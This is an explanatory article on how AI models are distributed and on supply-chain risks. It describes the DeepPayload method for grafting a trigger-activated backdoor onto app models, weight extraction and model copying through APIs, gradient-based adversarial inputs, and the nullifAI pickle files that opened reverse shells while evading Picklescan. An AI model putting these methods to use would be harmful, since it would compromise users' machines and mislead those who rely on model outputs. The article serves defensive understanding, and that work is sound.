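# How AI models are distributed, and the supply-chain risks this creates

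## What a model download contains and how it arrives

An AI model is a set of files that a program loads to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. Most of the data in those files is weights, the numbers set during training. Training a large model takes more computing power than most organisations can buy, so most users use a model trained by someone else. They download it from a public website, receive it inside an app or a device, or send their inputs to a company that runs it for them.

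Security researchers use the term "supply chain" for the path a model takes from training to use, by analogy with the path ordinary software takes from its developers to its users. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024) lists its components as computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications. Developers also make new models by training existing ones further or merging them, so a flaw in an original model can pass into everything built on it.

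Most public sharing runs through model hubs, websites where anyone can publish and download models. Hugging Face is the dominant one; ModelScope is another.

### What a repository holds

Each model on a hub has its own folder, called a repository. A language model's repository usually holds most of the following.

| Part | What it is | Data or instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, in one file or in several pieces called shards | Depends on the format: a safetensors file holds only numbers and their descriptions, while a pickle file can make the loading program run code |
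| Configuration | A short text file with the number of layers, the vocabulary size and other dimensions | Data, but the loading program acts on it |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules for cutting text into numbered pieces, or tokens | Mostly data |
| Chat template | A small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads | Instructions |
| Python code (optional) | Custom code for designs the standard libraries do not support | Instructions |
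| Model card | A page describing the model, its licence and its use | Text for people, who may follow its directions |

The configuration is the hardest entry to classify because it describes the model but also determines what a loading program builds and sometimes which code it fetches. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* calls it the model's "blueprint". *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites work by Ding and colleagues on malicious configurations that trigger code during loading while the model file itself stays unchanged.

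Protection has focused on the large binary files. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signed distributions and similar integrity checks rarely cover templates or configuration. In that paper's threat model, the attacker takes a harmless model, changes the accompanying files but not the weights, and uploads the bundle again. Users then mistake it for the official release.

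### Why reading the weights does not settle the matter

A safetensors file is safe to open, and anyone can print every number in it, but reading the numbers does not show what the model will do. A typical layer of a neural network computes h = f(Wx + b). It multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds a second set of weights b, applies a simple function f, and passes the result to the next layer. A large model repeats such operations over billions of weights, and in general no single weight represents a rule.

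A model can learn hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as giving a false answer whenever a certain phrase appears. Researchers call this a backdoor. In an ordinary program, a comparable condition, such as an instruction to delete files after a certain date, sits somewhere in the source or compiled code, where a patient analyst can find it. A model's backdoor may instead be spread over a great many weights that also serve other functions. Researchers can trace some behaviours to parts of a network, but no known method gives a complete account of what a large model will do.

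Running the model on test inputs can reveal a backdoor only if one of those inputs contains the trigger. Otherwise, the model appears normal. Testers can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible inputs of just twenty tokens.

The second difference between models and other software is how they are made. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, compares the two supply chains in a diagram, with training in the place of building (turning source code into a finished program). A sceptic can often rebuild an open-source program and compare the result with the published copy. Repeating a training run would require a similar amount of computing power and the original data, which many publishers do not release, and small differences in the order of arithmetic can still produce different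 weights. The recipient therefore usually has to trust the publisher's account of a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what anyone did to it.

### One download, step by step

Most users download and load a model with a single line of code. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, part of the manual for its Transformers library, shows one call that downloads a model's configuration and weights and loads both. That call involves several steps, and at almost every one the user relies on someone else.

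1. The program sends a name, such as `google-bert/bert-base-cased`. The part before the slash is the account and the rest is the model. The user trusts whoever controls that account, and trusts their own spelling too: Nguyen and colleagues mention research on malicious repositories whose names imitate popular ones.

2. The hub turns the name into a version. It keeps each repository's history in Git, the system programmers use to track changes in source code, where every saved state is a commit. A revision is a pointer to one of those states. It can be a branch, a tag or a commit's own identifier, and R Project's *hub_download*, the manual page of a download client, gives the branch "main" as the default. A branch moves forward whenever the owner saves a change. A program that names no revision therefore trusts whatever the owner, or anyone who has taken over the account, publishes next.

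3. The program fetches the files. It builds an address from the repository, the file name and the revision, and for files above a few megabytes that address can lead to a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies close to users, as Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* explains. The user now relies on the hub's operator and on the delivery network to send the right bytes.

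4. The files go into a cache, a folder on the user's own disk, so that the program need not download them every time. If the owner has since changed a file and the program asks for the latest version, it downloads the new one and keeps the old, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. An unchanged line of code can load different files in March and in April.

5. The library builds an empty model of the right shape. It can work out the design from the name or path the user supplied, as Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* describes. Where the repository brings its own Python code, a setting called trust_remote_code decides whether that code may run.

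6. The library loads the weights into the empty model. It takes safetensors files if the repository has them. Otherwise it may have to read pickle, which Hugging Face's own manual calls "unsecure".

Revision pinning, which means requesting one exact commit by its hash, is the practical protection at the second step. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, or from a whole saved state of a repository, and it changes if any byte changes. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* specifies that the commit hash must be full-length, not the seven-character abbreviation that programmers often use.

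A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that the file is harmless or that the right person made it. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the local cache names each stored file after an identifier that the hub supplies. If an attacker has replaced the file on the hub, the hub will supply the correct identifier for the attacker's file. A hash is more useful if the user got it earlier or from another source.

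The repository can also change while a download is in progress. Researchers at the security company Zafran found a flaw in how Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, handled such changes. The library sent two requests to the hub but checked for unapproved code only at the first, The Hacker News reported. Someone who changed the configuration between the requests could get code past the check and onto the user's machine. Version 0.38.0, released in early May 2026, fixed this flaw and two related ones. In principle, if both requests had been pinned to the same commit, they would have returned the same files.

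Nguyen and colleagues found evidence that developers do very little checking in practice. They looked for recurring patterns in public code that refers to models a scanner had flagged as unsafe, and found no pattern in which the code verified the model's provenance or cleaned the file before use. Developers mostly accepted the library's defaults, and some switched safeguards off. The evidence covers public Python code, so companies with private code may be more careful. According to their summary, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that existing safeguards often protect only in part and leave the user responsible for the rest.

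### The routes a model can take

Of the ways models are distributed, public hubs have the best data. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. theCUBE Research puts the total at 2.43 million in January of that year and 2.96 million in August. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025. By September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia was citing more than 18 million, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026).

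The hub also holds datasets and Spaces, which are applications that run on the site itself. Hugging Face published its autumn report, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, on 30 November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, 2026) cites the report's figures of 1 million datasets, 1.5 million Spaces and about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of the year. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories.

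According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6% of these models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. An attacker who uploads a model under an unknown name will therefore probably wait a long time for a victim. Imitating or taking over a popular name looks like a much better use of effort.

Nvidia agreed on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which operates the hub, for about $12.9 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Diario TI's *Hugging Face proyecta 100 millones de desarrolladores tras el acuerdo con Nvidia*. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open. Some technology bloggers have still urged people to save copies of the models they care about, as Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reported, and Hugging Face's chief executive replied that the site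 was not going anywhere.

Models also reach users through copies, which can be mirrors or re-uploads. A mirror is a second site that holds the same files as the first, so users can verify its copy against a hash from the original publisher. Re-uploads are harder to check because many of them differ from the original on purpose. The most common reason is quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In a simple version, a program divides each weight w by a scale s and stores only the nearest whole number q. When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of w, with an error of at most s/2 as long as q stays within the permitted range. A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little for the scales.

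Quantization changes nearly every byte of the weights, so a quantized copy's hash cannot match the original's. A user with the original file and the exact method could repeat the conversion and compare the results, but would then have little reason to download someone else's copy. In practice, the user trusts the publisher of the quantized copy as well as the original publisher.

Many people download a model from a copy uploaded by someone other than its developer. On 28 October, the hub's list of trending models showed 14,000 downloads for RecursiveSI's own repository for its model flint and 178,000 for a copy from the community account Unsloth. It showed 117,000 for DeepSeek's repository for V4.1-Flash-1017 and 1.38 million for a copy from the account ISTA-DASLab. Both copies were in GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally, which bundles the weights with settings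 and a chat template. Each copy had about twelve times as many downloads as the original, though download counters are crude and some of the gap may come from people trying several sizes of a model. Unsloth is the third-largest source of derived models on the hub, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

Container images further obscure a model's origin. An image packages a program with every file it needs, so that it runs the same way on any server. When a developer puts a model inside one, the image doesn't include the model's hub page or any warning on it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a small sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which scanners had flagged because loading its pickle file could run code. They found 594 references to it in 449 code repositories on GitHub, 24 models fine-tuned from it (trained further for a narrower purpose)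 and 82 Spaces that used it. Five of the code repositories distributed container images with the model inside.

Of the 16,977 flagged models in the study, 3,757 appeared in at least one public project. The flags came from a database run by Protect AI, a security vendor, and a flag is far from proof of an attack. A model's name in a source file also doesn't show that anyone loaded the model unsafely. The study is therefore better evidence of how widely models spread than of how many people were harmed.

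Peer-to-peer links distribute a model without a central site. The publisher posts a short link containing a hash, and the recipient's program downloads pieces of the file from other users' computers, using the hash to check each piece and reject any that have been altered. Those users therefore cannot tamper with the file, but the recipient still has to trust the source of the link, because a file from an attacker's link will also pass the check. Once enough people have copies of the file, nobody can recall it.

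Models also come built into phone apps, cars and cameras, and the owner may not know a model is there. The manufacturer chooses the file and sends the updates, so the owner can't check which model it is or pin a version. The manufacturer also gives a copy of its model to everyone who buys the product.

The last route is to use a model without downloading it, through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over a network. The user sends an input and receives only the output, so no file from the repository runs on the user's machine. Hugging Face offers this for many of the models it lists, through a service that its *Hub documentation* calls Inference Providers. With any API, the operator sees the inputs, and the user has to trust that the operator is running the model it names. If the operator got that model from a hub, every step of the download sequence still took place on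 the operator's computers.

### Who can harm whom

The risks run in two directions, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other.

Downloading a model can harm the recipient. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, name three ways this can happen: an attacker replaces the model with something malicious, the publisher trains it with a vulnerable version of a software framework, or the publisher trains it on poisoned or restricted data. A file can run code that steals passwords from the computer, or the model can mislead people who rely on its output by giving a false answer that someone planted. A file format that cannot run code protects the computer but does not remove planted answers. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose cryptographic signatures, which tie the files to a publisher, but these help only to the extent that the publisher deserves trust.

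Distributing a model can also expose the publisher or its customers to risk, because someone else holds the model. Having the full structure and weights is called white-box access, as opposed to being able only to send queries. The holder can copy a model that a company regards as its property. The holder can also use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output, and so search for an input that produces a wrong answer without sending the company any queries. If the same model runs in other people's phones or cameras, that input may produce a wrong answer there too.

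The holder can also change the model. Of the thirty models on the first page of the hub's trending list on 28 October, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, terms for versions altered to refuse fewer requests. The hub listed 2.18 million downloads for one of the four, which was derived from an image model in Alibaba's Qwen family. A publisher that releases weights openly may accept such changes, and the licence may well permit them, but a company that ships a model inside a paid app usually has not accepted them. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, advises such companies to keep the model on their own servers.

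## The ATLAS advice to serve models from the cloud, tested on phone apps

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) includes the advice to keep a model on the company's own servers in entry AML.M0017, "AI Model Distribution Methods". MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, still updates the catalogue. In the 2026.07 release, where the entry is only three sentences long, MITRE warns that putting models on edge devices (phones, cameras, sensors and other equipment in users' hands) gives attackers more to attack. It suggests running the model in the cloud instead, and computing the model's features there too. Features are the numbers a program derives from a raw input before passing them to the model, such as the size of a file or a count of certain words in it.

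MITRE links the entry to six attack techniques. The broadest is AML.T0044, Full AI Model Access, which is MITRE's name for white-box access. A 2021 study of Android apps shows what an attacker can do with that access. MITRE classes the study as an exercise, not an incident, because researchers carried it out.

### What the file offers that queries do not

Suppose an attacker wants to alter a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, yet the model misreads it. The attacker needs to know how the score s for the wrong answer moves when each number x_i in the image changes. Someone who holds the weights can compute all of these slopes in a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use in training. The attacker then moves every number by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

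x_i′ = x_i + ε · sign(∂s/∂x_i)

For small ε, the score rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. A colour image of 160 by 160 pixels contains 76,800 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

An attacker with query access has to estimate the slopes from the model's answers. The simplest method is to change one number at a time and compare the scores, which takes 76,801 queries for one step on that image. Better search methods need far fewer, but every query still passes through the owner's server, where it may cost money and leave a record. An attacker who has the file can do all of this on a private computer, and MITRE notes that such work is hard to detect.

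The file also lets the attacker change the model itself, which no number of queries can do. The phone-app study relied on this.

### Adding a trigger to a finished model

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed how to add a backdoor to a model taken from an app without retraining it. Earlier methods trained the backdoor into the weights, which is difficult once developers have frozen a model and optimised it for phones. Li and colleagues changed the model's structure instead, leaving the weights as they were.

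A model file for a phone describes a graph in which each node is a mathematical operation and each link carries numbers from one operation to the next. An attacker can find the input, which is the node with no links coming in, and the output, which is the node with no links going out, without understanding anything in between. Li and colleagues call their attack "black-box" for this reason, although it requires the file and MITRE lists it as a case of full access.

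They added a second path from input to output. On this path a small separate network, the trigger detector, looks for a chosen object in the image. The original model runs alongside it as before. A selector at the end then picks between the original answer f(x) and an answer t that the attacker has stored in the file:

output = m · t + (1 − m) · f(x)

m is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. Neural networks have no "if" statement, but multiplication and addition give the same result. When m is 0, the first term is zero and the user gets the normal answer, but when m is 1, the original model's answer disappears. In the paper's example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs reports "dog" with 99% confidence whenever a red alert icon is in the picture.

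The attacker trains the detector in advance, with no knowledge of the target. Li and colleagues used five photographs of each trigger and 13,394 images from ImageNet, a public collection. They pasted the trigger into those images at varying sizes, angles and brightness, and pasted other objects into further copies so that the detector would learn to respond only to the trigger. Training took about an hour per trigger. The detector has 30,625 weights, very few for an image model, and uses the strongest response from anywhere in the picture, so it can detect a small trigger in a corner.

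To test it on ordinary photographs, the researchers asked 30 people to each take 12 pictures of indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and faces. A quarter of the photographs had no trigger. The others showed an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter "T" or a face mask.

| Trigger | Share of triggers the detector found | Share of its alarms that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
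| Alert icon on a phone | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten "T" | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The "success rate of 93.5%" in the paper's abstract is the detector's overall accuracy for the easiest trigger, which counts photographs in which it correctly did nothing. The share of triggers found better measures how often an attack would work. By that measure, an attack using the handwritten letter would have failed about four times in ten. An attacker can improve the odds by holding the object closer or in better light.

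The added path slowed five widely used image classifiers by less than 2 milliseconds per image and lowered their accuracy on 2,000 clean images by only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A developer who ran the usual tests might well attribute such a small drop to something else.

### The 54 apps

To see how many real apps were vulnerable to the attack, Li and colleagues downloaded 43,507 apps from Google Play, including the 20,000 most popular. They searched for models in the formats of TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite, Google's tools for building models and running them on phones, and found 116 apps with at least one. A program then unpacked each of these apps, added the detector and selector to its model, and repackaged it.

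Of the 116 apps, 54 still worked. Twenty-one of these had more than 100,000 downloads, and one, a payment app, had more than 100 million. Others recognised traffic signs, checked faces at login or screened photographs for skin cancer. The researchers uploaded the altered apps to VirusTotal, a site that runs files through many antivirus engines, and no engine flagged any of them. Such engines mostly scan program code, which the attack had not changed.

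The attack failed on 62 apps. Thirty-four resisted repackaging, for instance by checking the developer's signature while running and shutting down if it did not match. In the other 28, the program could not read the model (18 apps), the model did not take colour images as input (eight), or the model used an incompatible number format (two). The researchers attributed these 28 failures to their prototype and thought a determined attacker could fix them. If so, only 29% of the apps had a defence that worked against this procedure.

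Here, "vulnerable" means only that the altered app ran without crashing. The paper shows the trigger changing the answer in three apps. One identified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a "no stopping" sign. Another, which used face recognition for login, accepted anyone who held up the trigger as a chosen user. The third, which reads banknotes aloud for visually impaired people, identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

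The attacker must also get the altered app onto someone's phone. MITRE includes this step in its account of the case and says it would require a supply-chain compromise, which the researchers did not attempt. Li and colleagues suggest other ways to attack. Some apps download their model after installation, so an attacker who controls the connection could swap the model during the download. Other apps keep the model in shared storage, where a malicious app could find it.

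If the models had been served from the cloud, the app would have contained no model file to add a detector to. However, anyone who can repackage an app can also rewrite its code to ignore the server's result and display a different one. This would be somewhat easier to detect, because antivirus engines do examine code. Serving models from the cloud protects better if the server also acts on the result. For example, a bank that compares faces and opens the account on its own computers does not depend on what the phone displays.

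### What a served model still gives away

Keeping the file on a server does not keep all its contents secret, because every answer carries some information about the weights. For a simple enough model, a few answers give away everything. Take a linear model with d inputs and an intercept b:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

An attacker first sends zero for every input, and the reply is the intercept, b. Next the attacker sets x₁ to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. The reply is w₁ + b, and subtracting b gives w₁. Repeating this for each remaining input recovers all the weights in d + 1 queries. With three inputs, replies of 20, 22, 15 and 20.5 mean an intercept of 20 and weights of 2, −5 and 0.5. Each reply supplies one equation and there are d + 1 unknowns, so fewer exact replies are not enough in general. If the service rejects zeros, the attacker can use any d + 1 queries that give independent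 equations.

Many simple models convert y into a probability p, but this barely helps the owner, because the attacker can recover y by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). Rounding helps a little more. If a linear service rounds its replies to two decimals, the attacker's estimate of each weight is off by at most 0.01, but an attacker who can send 100 instead of 1 cuts that error to 0.0001. Returning only "yes" or "no" is a stronger defence, since each reply then reveals at most one bit. In a separate entry, MITRE recommends withholding scores the application doesn't need, or lowering their precision.

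This method does not work on large neural networks, because they apply non-linear functions between their layers. But the last layer of a language model is usually linear. It multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a table of weights to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the table's h columns, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker can find h by counting how many of the collected lists are linearly independent, and can use the lists to work out the table, up to a change of coordinates.

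In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this last layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada (h = 1,024) and babbage (h = 2,048), for less than $20. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ada's last layer has about 51 million weights. They also found the exact h of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. The attack shows that an ordinary API can leak exact weights, though all the earlier layers stayed hidden. These models are several generations old, and prices from March 2024 are a poor guide to the cost of attacking the models that companies sell in 2026.

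It is cheaper to copy what a model does than to recover its weights. The attacker sends many inputs, records the answers and trains a second model to give the same ones. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes this technique as a way to avoid paying per query. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) applied it to commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings by comparing their lists. The researchers trained copies, starting from the public model BERT, and reported that these imitated the originals accurately and at low cost.

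Copies of this kind weaken the case for cloud serving more than the recovery of a single layer does, because the attacker has white-box access to the copy. With all its weights, the attacker can compute the slopes described above, then try the resulting inputs on the original. In a 2020 exercise recorded by MITRE, Berkeley researchers copied commercial translation services through their public interfaces. Inputs designed on the copy made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, produce vulgar text or drop sentences. Limiting the number of queries makes copying slower and more expensive, though MITRE concedes that it may not stop attacks that need only a few queries.

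Serving a model from the cloud can also expose many applications to the same flaw, because they all query the same large model. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* warns that an attacker may find one through the API and then use it against other applications built on that model.

The advice about features is based on a 2021 case in which researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of their own products. The product computed features of a program file on the customer's machine, such as header details and text strings, and sent them to a detector in the cloud. The researchers reverse-engineered the local software to learn which features it used. They collected harmless and malicious files, labelled them with the product's verdicts and trained a substitute detector on them. They then altered malware until the substitute classified it as harmless, and most of the altered files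 also evaded the real detector. Computing the features in the cloud would have hidden which ones the product used, but customers would have had to upload whole files.

Model files on a server aren't always private either. According to PromptRiskDB's *Full AI Model Access*, a third-party copy of ATLAS material, researchers at the security vendor Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries (stores of packaged software) exposed on the internet in 2023. The registries contained over 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without a password. About 70% of the registries also allowed outsiders to write to them, so an attacker could have replaced a model before it reached a company's servers, affecting all the company's users at once.

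### Models that have to ship

Some products can't use the cloud, or can use it only with drawbacks. If a driving aid waits 200 milliseconds for a server's reply, a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels almost three metres in that time. A banknote reader has to work in a shop with no signal. Several of the apps in the 2021 study handled photographs of skin or of people taking medicine, which users may prefer not to send to anyone. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* lists cost, choice of model, latency, offline operation and sovereignty (control over where data is processed) as reasons to run models locally.

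The simplest way to protect a shipped model is to encrypt its file. This stops someone who only unpacks the app, as the 2021 researchers did. But the phone must decrypt the weights to use them, so the key and the readable weights are both on the device at some point, and someone with full control of the phone can look for them in memory. Microsoft therefore distinguishes theft of stored files from theft while a program is running.

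Li and colleagues also recommend that apps check a signature on the model before using it, which is similar to the code-signing measure in ATLAS. This would catch a model swapped in storage or during a download. An attacker who repackages the whole app may be able to remove the check, but only by altering code. The researchers also suggest, without testing either measure, adding useless connections to the graph to make its real input and output hard to find, and scanning models for odd structures such as a second path around the whole network.

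Stronger protection needs hardware support. The app can decrypt and run the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor whose memory the rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read. Before sending the decryption key, the publisher can require attestation, hardware evidence of what software is running. The chip computes hashes of the software as it loads and signs them with a key built into the hardware. The publisher's server checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of approved versions, and releases the model's key only if they match.

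Microsoft builds its guidance on this exchange and adds conditions. The approval should expire and need renewing, because the device may change after the first check. The protected area has to include any graphics or AI chip that processes the weights, since otherwise a privileged program may be able to read them there. The publisher also needs evidence of the model's provenance, because a device with approved software can still load a poisoned model. An offline device has to make these checks itself without live updates, and the publisher cannot withdraw its approval while the device is offline.

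The design is sensible, but Microsoft sells cloud and security products, and its post contains no measurements, so readers can't tell how much these protections slow a model down or how well they withstand attacks. Readers can judge from the post which weaknesses the protections address in principle, but not how well they work on a phone.

The hardware does not by itself stop the device's owner from sending the protected model as many inputs as the app allows and reading the answers. If the model is linear, d + 1 queries are again enough to extract it. The publisher has no server log that would show unusual queries, and MITRE says that query limits may not protect against attacks on an offline model. The protected software could stop answering after a set number of queries, but an honest customer might also reach that limit.

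### Whom the advice protects

AML.M0017 is written for a company worried about what customers or thieves might do with its private model. It is good advice for that company because serving the model from the cloud removes the easiest way to get the weights and makes attackers go through an interface the company can monitor and restrict. The app's users also benefit, since there is no model file on their phones to tamper with.

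AML.M0017, the ATLAS advice to serve models from the cloud, does little for someone who downloads a stranger's model from a hub, because the publisher may be the attacker and already has full access to the model. A developer could follow the advice exactly by putting a model from an unknown account on the company's server, and the stranger's code could still run there as soon as the file loads. Using a copy hosted by another company moves the danger of malicious code to that company, and a backdoor in the weights gives the same planted answers from a server as from a laptop. MITRE has other entries for people who receive models, such as checking hashes, scanning files for unsafe calls and keeping an AI bill of materials.

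## The nullifAI models: files that run code when loaded

Two malicious models appeared on Hugging Face in early 2025. Researchers at ReversingLabs, a vendor of software-security scanners, found that loading either model's weights file would open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face checks uploads with a tool called Picklescan, which had not flagged the models as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. The case became public in February under the name nullifAI.

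ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than a campaign, because they did not imitate a popular model to attract downloads. One repository's name was just a long row of zeros, which hardly anyone would search for. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, normally packs its pickle files in a ZIP archive, but these were in 7z archives, so PyTorch's standard loading function could not read them. A victim would have had to unpack them some other way first. ReversingLabs thought the 7z format was probably also why Picklescan missed the attack.

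The models opened reverse shells on infected systems, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*, which reports on an analysis by ReversingLabs. ReversingLabs names no victims, but the case still matters because the attack used an ordinary feature of the file format rather than a bug in PyTorch.

### Pickle is a list of instructions

A running program holds a model in memory as linked objects, such as layers and the tables of weights inside them. Saving the model converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, and loading it converts the bytes back into objects, a process called deserialization. Pickle, Python's own format for this, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects.

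Each step is a short instruction called an opcode. Python includes a small interpreter, the pickle machine, which executes the opcodes in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values where instructions add or remove items at the top. When the machine reaches the opcode STOP, it returns the value on top as the finished object.

To load a list of two numbers, pickle only has to make an empty list, push the numbers and append them. More complicated objects need code from the library that defined them, so Python lets a class specify a function for pickle to call during loading, along with its arguments. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a class for tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model's weights. The saved tensor is an instruction to call a function that reads the weights from a file.

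Pickle therefore needs one opcode that imports a function by name and another that calls it. By default, the machine accepts almost any function that Python can import, whether or not it has anything to do with models. The following file makes Python print a word:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top at right |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
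| BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "hello" | `print`, `"hello"` |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
| REDUCE | Takes both off, calls `print("hello")` and pushes the result | `None` |
| STOP | Returns the top value and ends | empty |

The word "hello" appears on the screen at the fourth step. The loading program gets back `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because the file contains no model. Opening the file was enough to run a function its author chose. An attacker would choose a function that passes commands to the operating system, and those commands would run with all the user's permissions. The attacker can also put these steps before the instructions for a real model, so that the model still loads and works as expected.

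Security researchers have publicised the danger of Python's pickle module since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues. Python's documentation warns that the module "is not secure" and tells users to unpickle only data they trust. That advice is easy to follow when a program reads back its own files, but much harder on a hub where most publishers are strangers.

### Why a broken file can still attack

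The pickle machine executes each opcode as it reads it, without first checking the rest of the file. If the file above contained a fault just after REDUCE, loading would end with an error message, but "hello" would already be on the screen.

In the nullifAI files, the code for the reverse shell came first, and the instructions became invalid shortly afterwards. To test the effect, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that writes a short text file to disk, and a copy with one stray byte near the end. Loading the copy failed, but the text file still appeared. Picklescan flagged the intact version but reported only an error for the broken copy, because at the time it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions.

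Hugging Face then changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files, according to *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain compromises kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body. This closed that gap, but opening a pickle still runs the instructions in it. The two ways to deal with this are to use a format that contains no instructions or to limit the functions that the instructions can call.

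### Safetensors: a format with no instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. Its *Crate safetensors* describes the three parts of a safetensors file. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header comes next and is written in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. It lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The remaining bytes are the weights.

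Take a tensor called "weight" with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers:

0  1  2
3  4  5

Each 32-bit number takes four bytes, so the six numbers take 24. The header is:

`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

That is 62 characters. Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, part of the format's reference code, adds spaces until the header's length is a multiple of eight, which here means two spaces and a total of 64 bytes. The whole file is therefore 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes long:

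| Position in the file | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Header length: 64, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 bytes |
| 8–71 | The header and two spaces | 64 bytes |
| 72–95 | The six numbers, row by row | 24 bytes |

The format stores the least significant byte of a number first, so the header length starts with 64 and continues with zeros. The offsets 0 and 24 count from the start of the weights, not from the start of the file. The number in row i and column j, both counted from zero, begins at byte 72 + 4 × (3i + j). So the 3 at the start of the second row is at byte 84, and its four bytes are 0, 0, 64, 64.

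A program that reads this file copies numbers into a table of a specified shape. The format has no way to name a function, so it has no equivalent of the print example. The header may include free-form notes, but only as text.

The reader also checks that each tensor's space equals the product of its dimensions times the size of one number, which here is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. Each tensor must start where the previous one ended, and the last must end where the file ends. This rules out gaps among the weights, where an attacker could hide a second kind of file, and overlaps, which could let a small file expand to fill the computer's memory. The header can't exceed 100 megabytes, because a huge one could tie up the program that parses it.

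A program that reads such a simple format can be short. Hugging Face counts about 400 lines of code in its own reader, compared with 210,000 in the library behind H5, an older format used with TensorFlow. Short programs can have bugs too, but auditors have less code to check. Kellas and colleagues cite independent security audits of safetensors.

The layout also has practical advantages. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how a program can request the first eight bytes over the network and then only the header. The hub uses this method to display a model's details without fetching its weights. Several processors can also each load only the tensors they need. Hugging Face says this cut the loading time for BLOOM, a large language model, from ten minutes to 45 seconds on eight graphics chips. These benefits probably helped the format spread among developers who weren't worried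 about attacks.

Safetensors does not protect against attacks in a repository's Python code or chat template, or against a backdoor in the weights. The software that reads safetensors files does not check the weights' values, and accepts even infinities and NaN ("not a number"). Converting a pickle file to safetensors can also be dangerous, because someone has to load the pickle first, and an unrestricted loader would run the attack on that person's machine.

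### Restricted loading in PyTorch

Many existing models are available only as pickle, so PyTorch's developers also made pickle safer to load. In version 1.13 they added a setting called weights_only, which replaces the ordinary pickle machine with a restricted one. They made it the default in version 2.6, calling the change an important security improvement even though it broke existing programs.

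The restricted machine has an allowlist, a fixed set of permitted functions and classes that plain tables of weights need. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki to other PyTorch developers, explains that the machine doesn't import anything else that a file names. The print example would stop with an error, because `print` is not on the list. Pickle files can be dangerous even when they never leave the organisation that made them. The same post cites an intern at ByteDance who disrupted training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

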